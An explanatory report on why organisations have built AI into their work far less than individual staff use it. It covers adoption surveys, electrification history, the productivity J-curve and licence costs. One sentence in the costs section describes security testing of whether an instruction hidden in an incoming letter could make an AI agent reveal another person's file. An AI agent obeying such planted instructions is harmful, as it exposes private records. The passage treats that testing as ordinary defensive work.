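# Why access to AI tools does not by itself change organisations: infrastructure, funding and staff know-how as limits on adoption

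## What it means for an organisation to adopt AI

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a written request. It reached the general public in late 2022 with ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and many people now use such tools in their jobs. Far fewer organisations have changed how they operate because of it. Economists treat this as a question of diffusion, meaning how a technology spreads across people and organisations and how deeply they come to use it. Earlier workplace technologies were mostly introduced by employers, who had to buy the equipment and train the staff. As Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, AI also spreads through workers who start using it themselves, since they can open a chatbot in a web browser for little or nothing.

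In a hypothetical office that answers letters from the public, a clerk reads each letter, looks up the sender's record and writes a reply, which a supervisor checks and signs. The office has *access* to AI once its staff can open a chatbot, whether on an office licence or a private account. *Individual use* means a worker using an AI tool in the job, whether or not the employer supplied or approved it, as when the clerk pastes in a letter and edits the draft that comes back. This may save the clerk twenty minutes, but the reply still waits for the supervisor's signature, and the practice ends when the clerk leaves the job.

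*Organisational adoption* means building AI into an organisation's own processes, systems or services, so that its use does not depend on one person's choice. The letter office might connect a language model to its case records and have it sort the post and draft replies to routine enquiries. The supervisor could then sign those replies in batches while the clerks deal with disputes. An AI agent, a system that uses software to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, could also update the records. The management scholar Trevor Yu similarly argues in Nanyang Technological University's *The rise of ‘shadow productivity’ in the age of AI* (2026) that for a chatbot to become part of how a firm works, the firm has to organise its information so that it can be searched, connect the AI to its internal systems, and redesign the work so that someone is clearly accountable for the output.

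*Depth of use* is how much of an organisation's work involves AI and how many of its staff use it. An office that uses AI only to draft letters about parking has adopted it, and so has one that uses it for its letters, telephone enquiries and invoices. Until recently, official statisticians mainly asked businesses whether they used AI at all, and the first office could truthfully answer yes even if only one clerk used it.

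### Wide use, little depth: the British figures

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (July 2026) that, among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. The average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from about 1.4 to about 1.6. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, were the most common (18% of businesses), followed by tools for creating visual content (16%) and machine learning for data processing (12%).

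Counting technologies is a rough way to measure depth, as the ONS acknowledges. The letter office would count as using one technology both before and after it rebuilt its correspondence, since the clerk's chatbot and the new system both run on a language model. In June 2026 the ONS therefore began to ask directly about the extent of use. Of adopting businesses, 10% said they used AI extensively, or roughly one in thirty of all businesses with ten or more staff. Fifteen per cent said more than half of their employees used AI in their daily work. The questions are new, and larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure of the answer, but the results are consistent with the slow rise in the number of technologies used.

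The 35% figure is a generous measure of organisational adoption because the ONS counts light use by a few people the same as full integration into production. In manufacturing and in wholesale and retail, businesses using AI most commonly reported using free-to-use software, which may mean little more than individuals using it with their employer's knowledge.

### Why the worker rate and the business rate differ

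In May and June 2026, 55% of employees in Great Britain told the ONS that they used AI for work or education. Subtracting the 35% of businesses that use AI from this figure would not show how much use is hidden, because one figure is a share of people and the other a share of firms, and large firms both employ more people and adopt AI more often. In the UK, 49% of businesses with 250 or more staff use AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten.

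An invented economy of twenty firms and 400 workers shows how far this can go:

| Firms | Staff | Staff using AI | Adopted AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 small firms, 10 staff each | 130 | 0 | No |
| 6 small firms, 10 staff each | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 1 large firm | 210 | 160 | Yes |
| All 20 firms | 400 | 220 (55%) | 7 firms (35%) |

The two rates match the British ones exactly, yet every user works for a firm that has adopted AI. If fifty of the large firm's users worked instead at the thirteen firms that have not adopted it, both rates would stay the same, but nearly a quarter of all use would take place outside any adopting firm. The gap between the rates therefore does not show whether there is unapproved use.

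The ONS figures for workers and businesses also differ in what they cover. The employee question includes the self-employed and counts use for education, so an employee who uses a chatbot only for an evening course counts as a user. The business survey leaves out finance and insurance, public administration, and publicly provided health and education. A civil servant who drafts with a chatbot is therefore counted in the worker rate, but their ministry is excluded from the business rate.

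The share of workers who report using AI is much lower when the question is narrower. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveyed workers in seven countries in January and February 2026 about using generative AI for their jobs. It found that 43.0% did so in the United States, 36.3% in the UK and 25.6% in Italy, with an average of 32% across the six European countries. The UK figure is close to the ONS's figure of 35% for businesses but far below its 55% for employees. A few months of growth may explain part of the gap with the employee figure, but the wording of the question probably matters more.

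Individual use is limited too. The same economists combined days and hours of use and found that AI took up 5.2% of all American working hours, about double the share in the UK.

### How the survey method changes the rate

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States at the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%, depending on whom the researchers asked and how they counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys. The Census Bureau's survey of businesses gave 18% of firms, a household survey gave 41% of workers, counting only generative AI, and a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives gave 78%. Executive surveys also produce high figures elsewhere. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found 69% across four countries.

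Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how researchers weight firms. The Atlanta figure is the share of the labour force employed at firms that use AI, so a company with 5,000 staff counts a thousand times as much as one with five. Only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but they provide 56% of the jobs. Allen concludes that differences in firm size and sampling probably explain a considerable share of the gap between the two business surveys.

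*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) calculates AI use in two ways from the same Census Bureau survey answers. Eighteen per cent of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census and executive figures, so most of the gap has other causes.

Allen suggests several reasons why executives report more AI use than Census respondents do. Census respondents may think that only substantial use counts, since the Bureau originally designed its question to capture that. In late 2025, 10 to 11% of them said they did not know what their firm does with AI. Executives have a wider view of the company and may feel pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency. A large company has more places where somebody might be using AI, so its chief executive can more easily say yes. Nobody has measured how much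 each reason contributes to the gap.

The effect of question wording is easier to see. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this phrase left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The clerk's letters would therefore not have counted. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 18% when the Bureau changed the question to cover "any business function". The spread is wider in Europe, where 4% of EU firms used AI for production in 2025 and 20% used at least one AI technology for some purpose, according to Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the research paper behind the St. Louis Fed comparison.

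Adoption can be measured from spending records instead of questionnaires. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), the payments company Ramp, a persistent critic of the old Census question, put adoption at 46.6% of businesses in January 2026. A paid subscription is evidence of access, but it shows little about how anyone uses the tools. Spending records also miss free tools.

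The executive figure is also best read as a measure of access. Allen calls it a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools, and recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI. On that reading, most Americans work somewhere that has AI, about two in five use it themselves, and under a fifth of firms reported using it at the end of 2025.

The Census rate has risen since then. The consultancy Kent Applied's table of the official series, in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows a rise from 17.3% of employer businesses in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, the last figure before the survey's wording changed. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, following an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called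 AI. The change seems to have made little difference so far, as the rate was 25.0% for the period ending 1 November. Willison's averages over six surveys to early October show 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff using AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

These rates do not show that adoption is lower in the United States than in the UK, because the ONS headline figure leaves out the smallest businesses and the ONS asks about a list of technologies. AI adoption looks similarly deep in the two countries. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of American adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about 10% of the businesses they approached responded, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

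### Use that employers have not approved

Staff also use AI without their employer's approval, a practice often called shadow AI. Arntz and colleagues analysed a representative survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany from the second half of 2024. They found that 64% used AI tools at least occasionally and about 20% did so often, while 10 to 27% of German firms had adopted AI, depending on the survey. The employee survey used a broad definition of AI that included translation programs and voice assistants. Only about a third of users said that their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Of those, 45% were regular users, compared with 23% of those who had found their main tool themselves.

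Employers may know about and tolerate AI tools that they did not introduce. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey in which 57% of employees using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports Census data from respondents who answer on behalf of their business. They said that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some of these firms know that individual workers use AI but have not adopted it themselves.

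Concealed use of AI at work appears to be less common than talk of shadow AI might suggest. The Conversation's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025) cites a government review of several studies, in which 21 to 27% of workers used AI without their manager's knowledge. Some felt that it was cheating, and others feared looking lazy. Employers have only a vague idea of how their staff use AI. When the German industry association Bitkom surveyed 604 companies, 8% said that private use of AI tools for work was widespread among their staff, 17% knew of isolated cases, and another 17% were unsure but assumed that it happened, according to Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025).

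Commercial surveys of AI use at work produce widely different figures. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that the computer maker Lenovo found up to a third of staff at large employers using AI without oversight from the IT department. An online poll of 1,020 employees in May 2026, covered in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, found that 76% had used tools they sourced themselves. Both results can be right, because Lenovo measured use without supervision while the poll measured whether employees had found the tools themselves.

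Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the difference between American surveys, given how many executives report that their firms use AI. But unapproved use can still hold back adoption. A supervisor who does not know that a clerk drafts letters in half the time with AI has no reason to reorganise the job around it, and the other clerks do not learn the method. Yu calls these hidden gains "shadow productivity".

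Better measurement would narrow the gap between individual use and organisational adoption, but the figures for depth of adoption would still be low. There are four main explanations. The first is that AI benefits an organisation only when managers reorganise the work and change who has authority over it, so faster drafting achieves little while every letter still needs the same signature. The second is that organisations lack the money and infrastructure to connect AI to old computer systems and scattered records. The third is that clerks and managers may not know where AI would help in their particular work or how to use it well there. The fourth is that the tools may still make too many mistakes, or fit real work too poorly, for an organisation to depend on them.

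## The view that work and authority must be reorganised first

On the reorganisation view, access to AI has changed so few organisations mainly because managers have added it to work that was arranged without it. The best-known evidence comes from factories, whose owners faced a similar problem when they switched from steam to electricity.

### How factories took up electricity

In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that put them in the wrong order for the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

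At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. Some owners then adopted group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that they could run one department while the others stood idle. Only unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, let them get rid of the shafts.

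Without shafts, owners could redesign the factory. They could place machines in the order of the work, move them without stopping the others, and run overhead cranes through space that the shafts had blocked. The saving on power mattered much less, since energy was typically 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Devine cites the engineer F. B. Crocker, who reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker was summarising manufacturers' own reports to technical societies, which probably covered successes more than failures.

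The change took about forty years. The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, counts from 1881, when Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations. Electricity drove about 5% of mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed 50% only in the 1920s. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work in manufacturing grew by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. David found that the 1920s surge was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the new factories saved on buildings and equipment.

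David argued in 1990, in a passage quoted in the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, that the delay occurred because owners could not profitably replace factories that still worked. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, reached a similar conclusion from North Carolina factory records from 1905 to 1926. Established manufacturers had already paid for older technology, which kept them from taking full advantage of electricity.

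But Damron stresses that factories also needed long-distance transmission lines and financial institutions that would lend for electrification. By David's account, engineers had the main components of a universal electricity supply in place only around 1902 or 1903. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade to 1902 and by 6.8% a year in the next decade. In the early 1890s, large factories could still run their machines more cheaply on steam, so owners who kept their steam engines then may have been right. The case for reorganisation is strongest for the later years, when power was cheap and many factories still had shafts.

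### Computers and decentralised work

Computers are a more recent example. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) used data on individual firms to test whether computers and new ways of organising work are complements, meaning that each raises the return on the other. They looked at which inputs firms used together and how productive the combinations were. They found that information technology complemented broader jobs for front-line workers, more decentralised decisions and more self-managing teams, and that both the technology and the new organisation complemented skilled staff. The version published in 2002 added new products and services to the list.

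If this is right, a firm that buys computers but keeps its hierarchy unchanged will gain less than one that also reorganises. However, the evidence comes from firms that made their own choices, and a well-run firm might buy good computers, train its staff and delegate decisions without any of these depending on the others. The study also concerns technology that gave front-line staff more information, so it does not show that every use of AI works best with decentralised decisions.

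David describes how easily firms can adopt a general-purpose tool without reorganising. In the 1980s the personal computer displaced machines built for particular tasks, such as dedicated word processors. Staff produced better-looking documents and more of them, but their employers made little progress in changing how groups worked together. For example, once staff typed business letters on computers, their firms also needed company formats, style sheets, repairs, file servers and rules for archiving, and this extra work could use up the time that the computer saved. Firms tended to begin with whatever was easiest to organise, and chatbots are among the easiest tools to introduce in this way.

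### The productivity J-curve

A firm that does reorganise may look worse for a time. It has to put money and effort into the training, data, software and reorganised work that a technology requires before it brings a return. Much of this complementary investment never appears in the accounts as an asset. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this omission distorts productivity statistics with the arrival of a general-purpose technology, which is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions.

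Statisticians calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as the output growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital. Take a firm that sells output worth Y, employs N workers at a wage w, and uses C units of equipment at a yearly cost of c each. Writing g( ) for a growth rate:

TFP growth = g(Y) − (wN/Y) × g(N) − (cC/Y) × g(C)

Suppose the firm also produces something that statisticians do not record, such as better procedures. It produces I units of this each year, each worth z. The firm's full output is Y + zI, but statisticians see only Y, so they miss output growth of (zI/Y) × g(I). This makes measured productivity growth too low.

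The procedures also build up into a stock of intangible capital, K, and each unit of it yields r a year in extra output. Statisticians see that output but do not count K as an input. They therefore credit its contribution, (rK/Y) × g(K), to productivity, which makes measured growth too high. Together the two errors give the formula:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rK/Y) × g(K) − (zI/Y) × g(I)

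In the early years the firm rapidly increases its investment while it has almost no stock, so the negative term is larger. Later the investment levels off or falls while the stock is large and productive, and the positive term becomes larger. Once both have settled, the error in the growth rate disappears. The resulting dip and rise in measured productivity is called the productivity J-curve.

For a single firm, the formula is easier to use with K × g(K) written as the change in K, which is the same thing. The error is then (r × change in K − z × change in I) ÷ Y, where Y is the previous year's sales. Suppose the letter office is a private contractor that sells £10 million of replies a year and keeps the same staff and equipment throughout. In each of years 1 and 2, its staff spend a tenth of their time cleaning up records, rewriting procedures and training people instead of working on replies.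 Every £1 million of this work later adds £0.2 million a year to sales.

| Year | Unrecorded investment (£m) | Intangible capital at start of year (£m) | Sales (£m) | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 9.0 | −10.0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.2 | +2.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.4 | +13.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 0% |

In year 1, investment rises by £1 million and the stock has not changed, so the error is −1.0 ÷ 10.0, or −10%. In year 3, the larger stock adds £0.2 million and ending the investment frees £1 million of staff time, so the error is 1.2 ÷ 9.2, or 13%.

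True productivity never changes in this example. In year 1 the staff still produce £10 million of value, but £1 million of it is procedures that nobody counts. The owners nevertheless lose £1.8 million of real sales over the first two years and need four and a half years at the higher level to earn it back, even ignoring interest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate how large this effect is in the American economy. They treated part of the gap between a firm's market value and its recorded assets as intangible capital. After adjusting for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software, they put the level of American TFP 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. They judged that the effect of AI was still small but growing. The method depends on investors being roughly right about what firms own, and during a stock-market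 bubble it would count some of their optimism as capital.

### AI in American factories

The J-curve is a claim about measurement, but new technology can also disrupt work and lower output without creating any hidden asset. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to observe this disruption directly. They worked with the Census Bureau on a mandatory survey covering 2021 and analysed about 28,500 manufacturing plants. They also linked a survey on AI use in 2017 to the records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. They estimate that about 23% of American plants used any AI in 2021, for tasks such as inspecting products by camera or predicting when a machine needs maintenance. The data predate ChatGPT.

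McElheran and colleagues combined the survey answers into an index of how intensively each plant used AI. They compared plants while controlling for differences in size, industry, equipment, management and other technology. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had total factor productivity about 1.3% lower. When they followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2%.

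A third method gave a productivity loss of about 44%. Plants that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that no survey captures, so the researchers used a factor that affects AI use but should not otherwise affect productivity: whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. The 44% applies only to plants whose AI use depended on this factor, about 3% of the sample, and these tended to have less of their information in digital form.

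This larger figure is fragile because plants whose managers did not name the barrier used only about 0.08 standard deviations more AI than the others. The method attributes the whole productivity gap between the two groups to this small difference, so it magnifies the effect of any other cause about twelvefold. Several checks by McElheran and colleagues support the direction of the result more than its size. A loss of a few per cent is the safer estimate for a typical adopter.

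The losses were mainly at older plants, and the researchers found no clear loss at plants less than 25 years old. Losses were also smaller at firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets and at plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, which gives AI a steady process to learn from. Plants also became more productive when other plants in the same firm adopted AI.

Older plants that used more AI also gave up management routines that had served them well. Fewer of their front-line employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that giving up these routines accounts for roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants, although they estimated a third in an earlier draft from April 2025. The routines had let workers report problems that managers could not see, and the AI systems did not replace that knowledge, at least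 at first.

Three other changes persuaded the researchers that the dip was not just a measurement error: plants that used more AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Putting effort into unrecorded assets would have made output look low, but would not by itself explain the build-up of half-finished goods. That build-up would be expected if one stage of production changed and the next could not keep pace.

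The evidence for the later rise is weaker. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster up to 2021, by about 0.8% in employment and 0.3% in sales per worker for each standard deviation on the index. If the two productivity measures are roughly comparable, the average firm had made up less than a fifth of its earlier 2% loss. Younger firms did better. The figures leave out firms that closed in the meantime, and the researchers say the figures probably overstate the gains. They could not find the point at which adoption begins to benefit firms.

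The managers' answers only modestly support the reorganisation view. When asked what had prevented or delayed the use of AI, 43% named cost, 28% could not identify a use for it, 12% cited a lack of expertise and 9% cited employees' attitudes. Those who named cost may have included the cost of reorganising, but the survey does not distinguish this from the price of the technology.

### Who decides, who answers for errors and who gains

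In an office, changing who may decide what is the equivalent of moving the machines. Suppose six clerks each write ten letters a day and their supervisor can check sixty. If AI lets each clerk write fifteen, the supervisor receives ninety drafts a day and the backlog grows by thirty. The office still sends only sixty letters a day, so the public waits as long as before.

The clerks can change how they draft letters but not the rule that a supervisor signs each one, which the head of department or the legal team may control. The IT department controls access to the case records, and in a public body procurement rules may limit which system the office can buy. The people responsible for these rules and systems can each block the new arrangement, and none of them gains much by approving it. Change is hardest in organisations where no single manager has authority over every step in producing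 a letter.

The signature also determines who is responsible for mistakes. If an AI system drafts a letter that wrongly refuses a refund, the fault may lie with the model, its instructions, an outdated record or the supervisor who approved the batch. A supervisor who remains personally responsible for every letter will sensibly read every letter, so the delay remains. To sign in batches, the supervisor needs a different rule, such as reading every refusal and one in twenty of the other replies. Someone more senior must also accept that a few errors will get through and agree not to blame the supervisor for them. An office that cannot accept those errors should keep requiring a signature on each letter, even though this is slow.

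Whether clerks reveal their use of AI also depends on who keeps the time saved. A clerk who finishes an hour early can take on more varied work, go home less tired or say nothing. If the office responds by raising the daily quota or cutting a post, the clerk who revealed the method has made colleagues worse off. That risk is a more practical reason to hide the use of AI than the fear of looking lazy.

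The manufacturing study gives some indirect evidence about these incentives. The staff cuts at plants that used more AI suggest that workers' fears have some basis. McElheran and colleagues also found slightly less AI use at plants that tied pay to production targets and quickly dismissed or reassigned weak performers, and slightly more at unionised plants. This may be because workers with more protection have less to lose when a new method saves labour, but the researchers did not test this explanation. The associations are also small and concern plants' official use of AI, not hidden use.

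Managers may have reasons to resist reorganisation. A supervisor whose job consists of checking letters has little to gain from a system that needs fewer checks, and a department head whose budget depends on staff numbers may lose funding if the work needs fewer people. In the worked example, a manager who approves the redesign reports a 10% fall in productivity in the first year, and the firm does not recover its lost sales until the middle of year 7. A manager who expects to change jobs after three years would leave before then, and so would do better to buy licences and report how many staff have logged in.

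Resistance is not always self-interested, however. A supervisor who objects to dropping a check may know what problems it catches. The older factories that let their review routines lapse did reorganise, and they appear to have done worse as a result. Proponents of reorganisation therefore need to specify which changes help, and there is much less evidence on this than there is that something has to change.

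### Whether the J-curve can be proved wrong

Managers can use a theory that predicts early losses to excuse any failure. If the contractor in the example had spent year 1 on procedures that turned out to be useless, its sales would have fallen by the same 10%, and its managers could have said that the gains were still to come. David quotes the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt, who complained in 1997 that the "long run" in which computers would bring gains was uncomfortably vague. David favoured the idea of a slow transition, but he accepted that some investments never produce gains and that nothing about the path of a new technology is "foreordained".

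Even the electrical case is open to dispute. The Cambridge scholars Ristuccia and Solomou use the spread of electricity in the early twentieth century to challenge the theory of general-purpose technologies, particularly its claim that such a technology must bring a lasting rise in productivity. Economists also chose electricity as an example after they knew it had succeeded. A list of technologies that caused early disruption and then faded would be a fairer sample, and it would probably weaken the case for waiting for gains.

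The J-curve theory could, however, be proved wrong. It requires investment, so a firm that bought licences, changed nothing else and saw no benefit is not in the dip of a J-curve. Managers who say their firm is in the dip should be able to point to the hours spent on training, records and new procedures. The theory also limits how long they can wait for gains. In the model of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the later gains must be worth as much as the investment cost, if the investment was worthwhile. Once the contractor stops investing, its sales should exceed £10 million. If they only return to £10 million and stay there, it has built nothing of value. Managers can write down the expected gain and its date before they start, which makes it harder to move the deadline afterwards.

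McElheran and colleagues also predicted that older firms would suffer most, because they had more established routines for AI to disturb, and their data supported this. If young and old plants had lost equally, poor technology would have been a better explanation than reorganisation. The result does not rule out poor technology, since AI may also work less well with an old plant's equipment and records.

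The most direct test would compare four groups of similar organisations: one with AI alone, one with redesigned work alone, one with both and one with neither. If the reorganisation view is right, the group with both should gain clearly more than the AI-only and redesign-only groups combined. If AI alone did just as well after several years, or if redesign alone produced the whole improvement, the view would be wrong. Researchers would have to assign organisations to the groups at random, because those that choose to redesign their work are probably better run to begin with. The experiments with start-ups and with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which later sections describe, come closer to this standard than the studies of factories and computers.

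## The view that money and infrastructure are the limit

Even if the letter office agreed on new rules for checking and signing letters, it might still be unable to build AI into its correspondence. Its case records might be on a system that other programs cannot read, or its budget might cover chatbot licences but not connecting the chatbot to other systems. On this view, organisations have changed little because the chatbot is the cheap part of what they need, and many have not built or cannot afford the rest.

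### What an AI tool needs beneath it

The most basic requirements are a computer and a steady internet connection. A language model usually runs in a supplier's data centre, so even individual staff cannot use it without them. Most offices have both, though some schools do not.

Organisations also need identity and access controls, which establish who a user is and which records they may open. A clerk may have had permission for years to open a folder of staff appraisals without knowing it existed. An AI tool that searches everything the clerk is allowed to see will find the folder and may quote from it. The office then has to correct its permissions or keep the tool away from its files. An AI agent needs stricter controls because it can change records as well as read them. If the office doesn't log the agent's actions, nobody can trace a wrong refund afterwards.

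The office also needs usable data. Its files may list the same person under two spellings, store old letters as scanned images, and contain three versions of the refund policy. Experienced clerks know which version applies, but a model that receives all three may write a fluent reply based on the wrong one. The supervisor then has to look everything up again, which uses up the time saved on drafting.

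To work with a record, an AI tool must connect to the system that holds it, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request information or actions from another. Many government departments run on legacy systems, which are old computer systems that are hard to update, connect to or support, and these may not have an API. Without one, a clerk has to copy each record into the chatbot and copy the reply back out, so the office doesn't move beyond individual use, however good the model is.

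The last layer is access to a model on suitable terms. The contract must specify where the supplier may process personal data and whether it may use that data for training. It must also provide enough capacity for busy days. If the office's lawyers reject the terms, some staff will turn to private accounts.

A gap in one layer can waste the money spent on the others. Economists call the shortage that currently limits the result a binding constraint. Until it is relieved, fixing any other shortage changes little. For example, an office with duplicate records gains little from a better model, and tidying the records does little good if the office's case system has no API.

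### What the whole system costs

Licences are the most visible cost. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, at $30 per user per month. Customers must already have a qualifying Microsoft subscription, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot License*.

Microsoft's business plans include everyday AI in the licence but charge extra, according to use, for work that a user hands off to the system. Custom-built agents start at $200 a month for 25,000 credits, the units in which Microsoft meters their work, according to AlphaBOLD's *Guide to Microsoft Copilot Pricing & Licensing*. A finance department can predict a licence bill from the number of staff, but a usage bill depends on how much work people give the agents. In *Australian AI readiness drops* (Page, 2026), Graeme Beardsell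 of Kyndryl, which sells IT infrastructure services, advises organisations to manage their use of tokens to avoid unexpected bills as they expand. Tokens are the fragments of text by which suppliers often measure usage.

Most of the other costs are labour. Programmers must connect the model to the case records, and people who know the records must merge duplicates and retire old policies. Security specialists need to test, for example, whether an instruction hidden in an incoming letter could make an agent reveal somebody else's file. Staff spend paid hours in training. After launch, someone must keep checking samples of the replies, because the supplier will update the model and the office will change its policies.

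### How much time staff would have to save

Suppose an organisation's office staff already use Microsoft 365 E5, a high-end subscription, and it wants to add Copilot and controls over what people and agents can access. *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026) describes a bundle that contains all of these. SAMexpert's *Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing Guide* puts E5 alone at $60 from July 2026, so the upgrade costs $39 per person per month at list price, though Microsoft has already begun to offer discounts.

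The licence and credit prices in the table are real. The quantities and the other costs are invented, including a staff cost of $50 an hour and a working year of 220 eight-hour days.

| Cost | Calculation | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade from E5 to E7 | $39 × 12 months × 1,000 staff | $468,000 |
| Usage charges for agents | 10 packs of credits × $200 × 12 months | $24,000 |
| Integration, data repair and security review | $480,000 once, spread over three years | $160,000 |
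| Training time | 6 hours × 1,000 staff × $50 once, spread over three years | $100,000 |
| Continuing checks and support | 3 new full-time staff | $264,000 |
| Total | | $1,016,000 |

This comes to $1,016 per person per year, and the time that each person must save is:

minutes per day = $1,016 ÷ 220 days ÷ ($50 ÷ 60 minutes) ≈ 5.5

Saving about two minutes a day would cover the cost of the $30 Copilot licence alone, so a manager who counts only the licence sees roughly a third of the saving required. The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the tool. If only a quarter of the staff do, each of them has to save about 22 minutes a day.

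The costs of integration and checking do not fall in proportion to the number of staff, so smaller organisations have to save more time per person to break even. In the extreme case, where a firm of 100 people pays as much for integration and checking as the firm of 1,000, each person in the smaller firm has to save about 26 minutes a day. This may be one reason why large firms adopt AI more often.

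For the larger organisation, five and a half minutes sounds easy. If everyone saves exactly that much, the organisation gains about 20,300 hours a year, as much as eleven or twelve full-time employees work. But it still pays the same thousand salaries, and its spending has risen by about $916,000 a year. (The training hours add nothing to spending, because they come out of existing pay.)

The organisation has gained staff time but has made no cashable saving, meaning one that reduces spending. To recover the money, it would have to cut overtime, hire fewer agency workers or leave about eleven posts empty. That is difficult when the gain is spread over a thousand jobs, with only about a ninetieth of a post freed in each. Managers would have to move work between people until whole posts became free, which is the kind of reorganisation the previous section described.

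The other way to benefit is to produce more. A contractor that charges per letter earns more if its customers want more letters. A public office that answers more letters serves people better, and that may be worth paying for, but the office gets no extra income to cover the cost.

Few organisations seem to have reached the savings they hoped for. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports that 3% exceeded their cost-saving targets through productivity gains, according to Gartner, which sells research and advice to businesses. The other 97% would include any organisation that met its target exactly or got halfway there, so the figure does not establish TechSpot's conclusion that they could not achieve savings through productivity alone. Kelly (2026), in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*, says the same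 3% achieved their "desired cost savings". Either way, the figure depends on how ambitious the targets were.

### How budget rules favour licences over foundations

In the example, the first year costs about $1.54 million, because it includes all the integration and training, and each later year costs $756,000. Staff would have to save 8.4 minutes a day to cover the first year's cost and 4.1 minutes a day after that. The savings will probably start late, since the new connections take months to build. A finance director who looks at one year at a time may therefore reject a project that would pay for itself over three years.

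Annual budgets also affect what managers buy. If the letter office must spend its money by March and cannot promise any for April, it can easily buy twelve-month licences but cannot safely hire a team to spend eighteen months repairing its records. The money therefore goes to the AI tool, while the infrastructure beneath it stays unchanged.

Many organisations, especially public ones, also separate investment budgets from running budgets. Investment budgets pay for lasting things such as buildings and equipment, while running budgets pay for salaries and regular bills. This suited an office that bought its own servers and used them for ten years. But AI subscriptions, usage charges, training and checks are mostly running costs. An office may have investment money that it cannot spend on them, and have to pay for them from the same budget as its clerks' salaries. Or it may buy a new system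 with investment money but have no running budget for the staff who will check the system's output.

Prices can also change during a budget year. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that list prices for its main business subscriptions would change the following July. TechSpot reports that almost four in ten companies are over their AI budgets. Some managers do not know how much their part of the organisation has spent on AI. In a Gartner survey of 1,303 respondents between January and April 2026, about 11% could not give a figure for 2025, according to Gibson (2026) in *Businesses still battle to scale AI*.

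### Whether leaders blame budgets or data

Business leaders ranked budget as the greatest barrier to expanding AI, but most said that more money alone was not the answer, according to *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier* (Hale, 2026). They saw data and misaligned priorities as the biggest problems.

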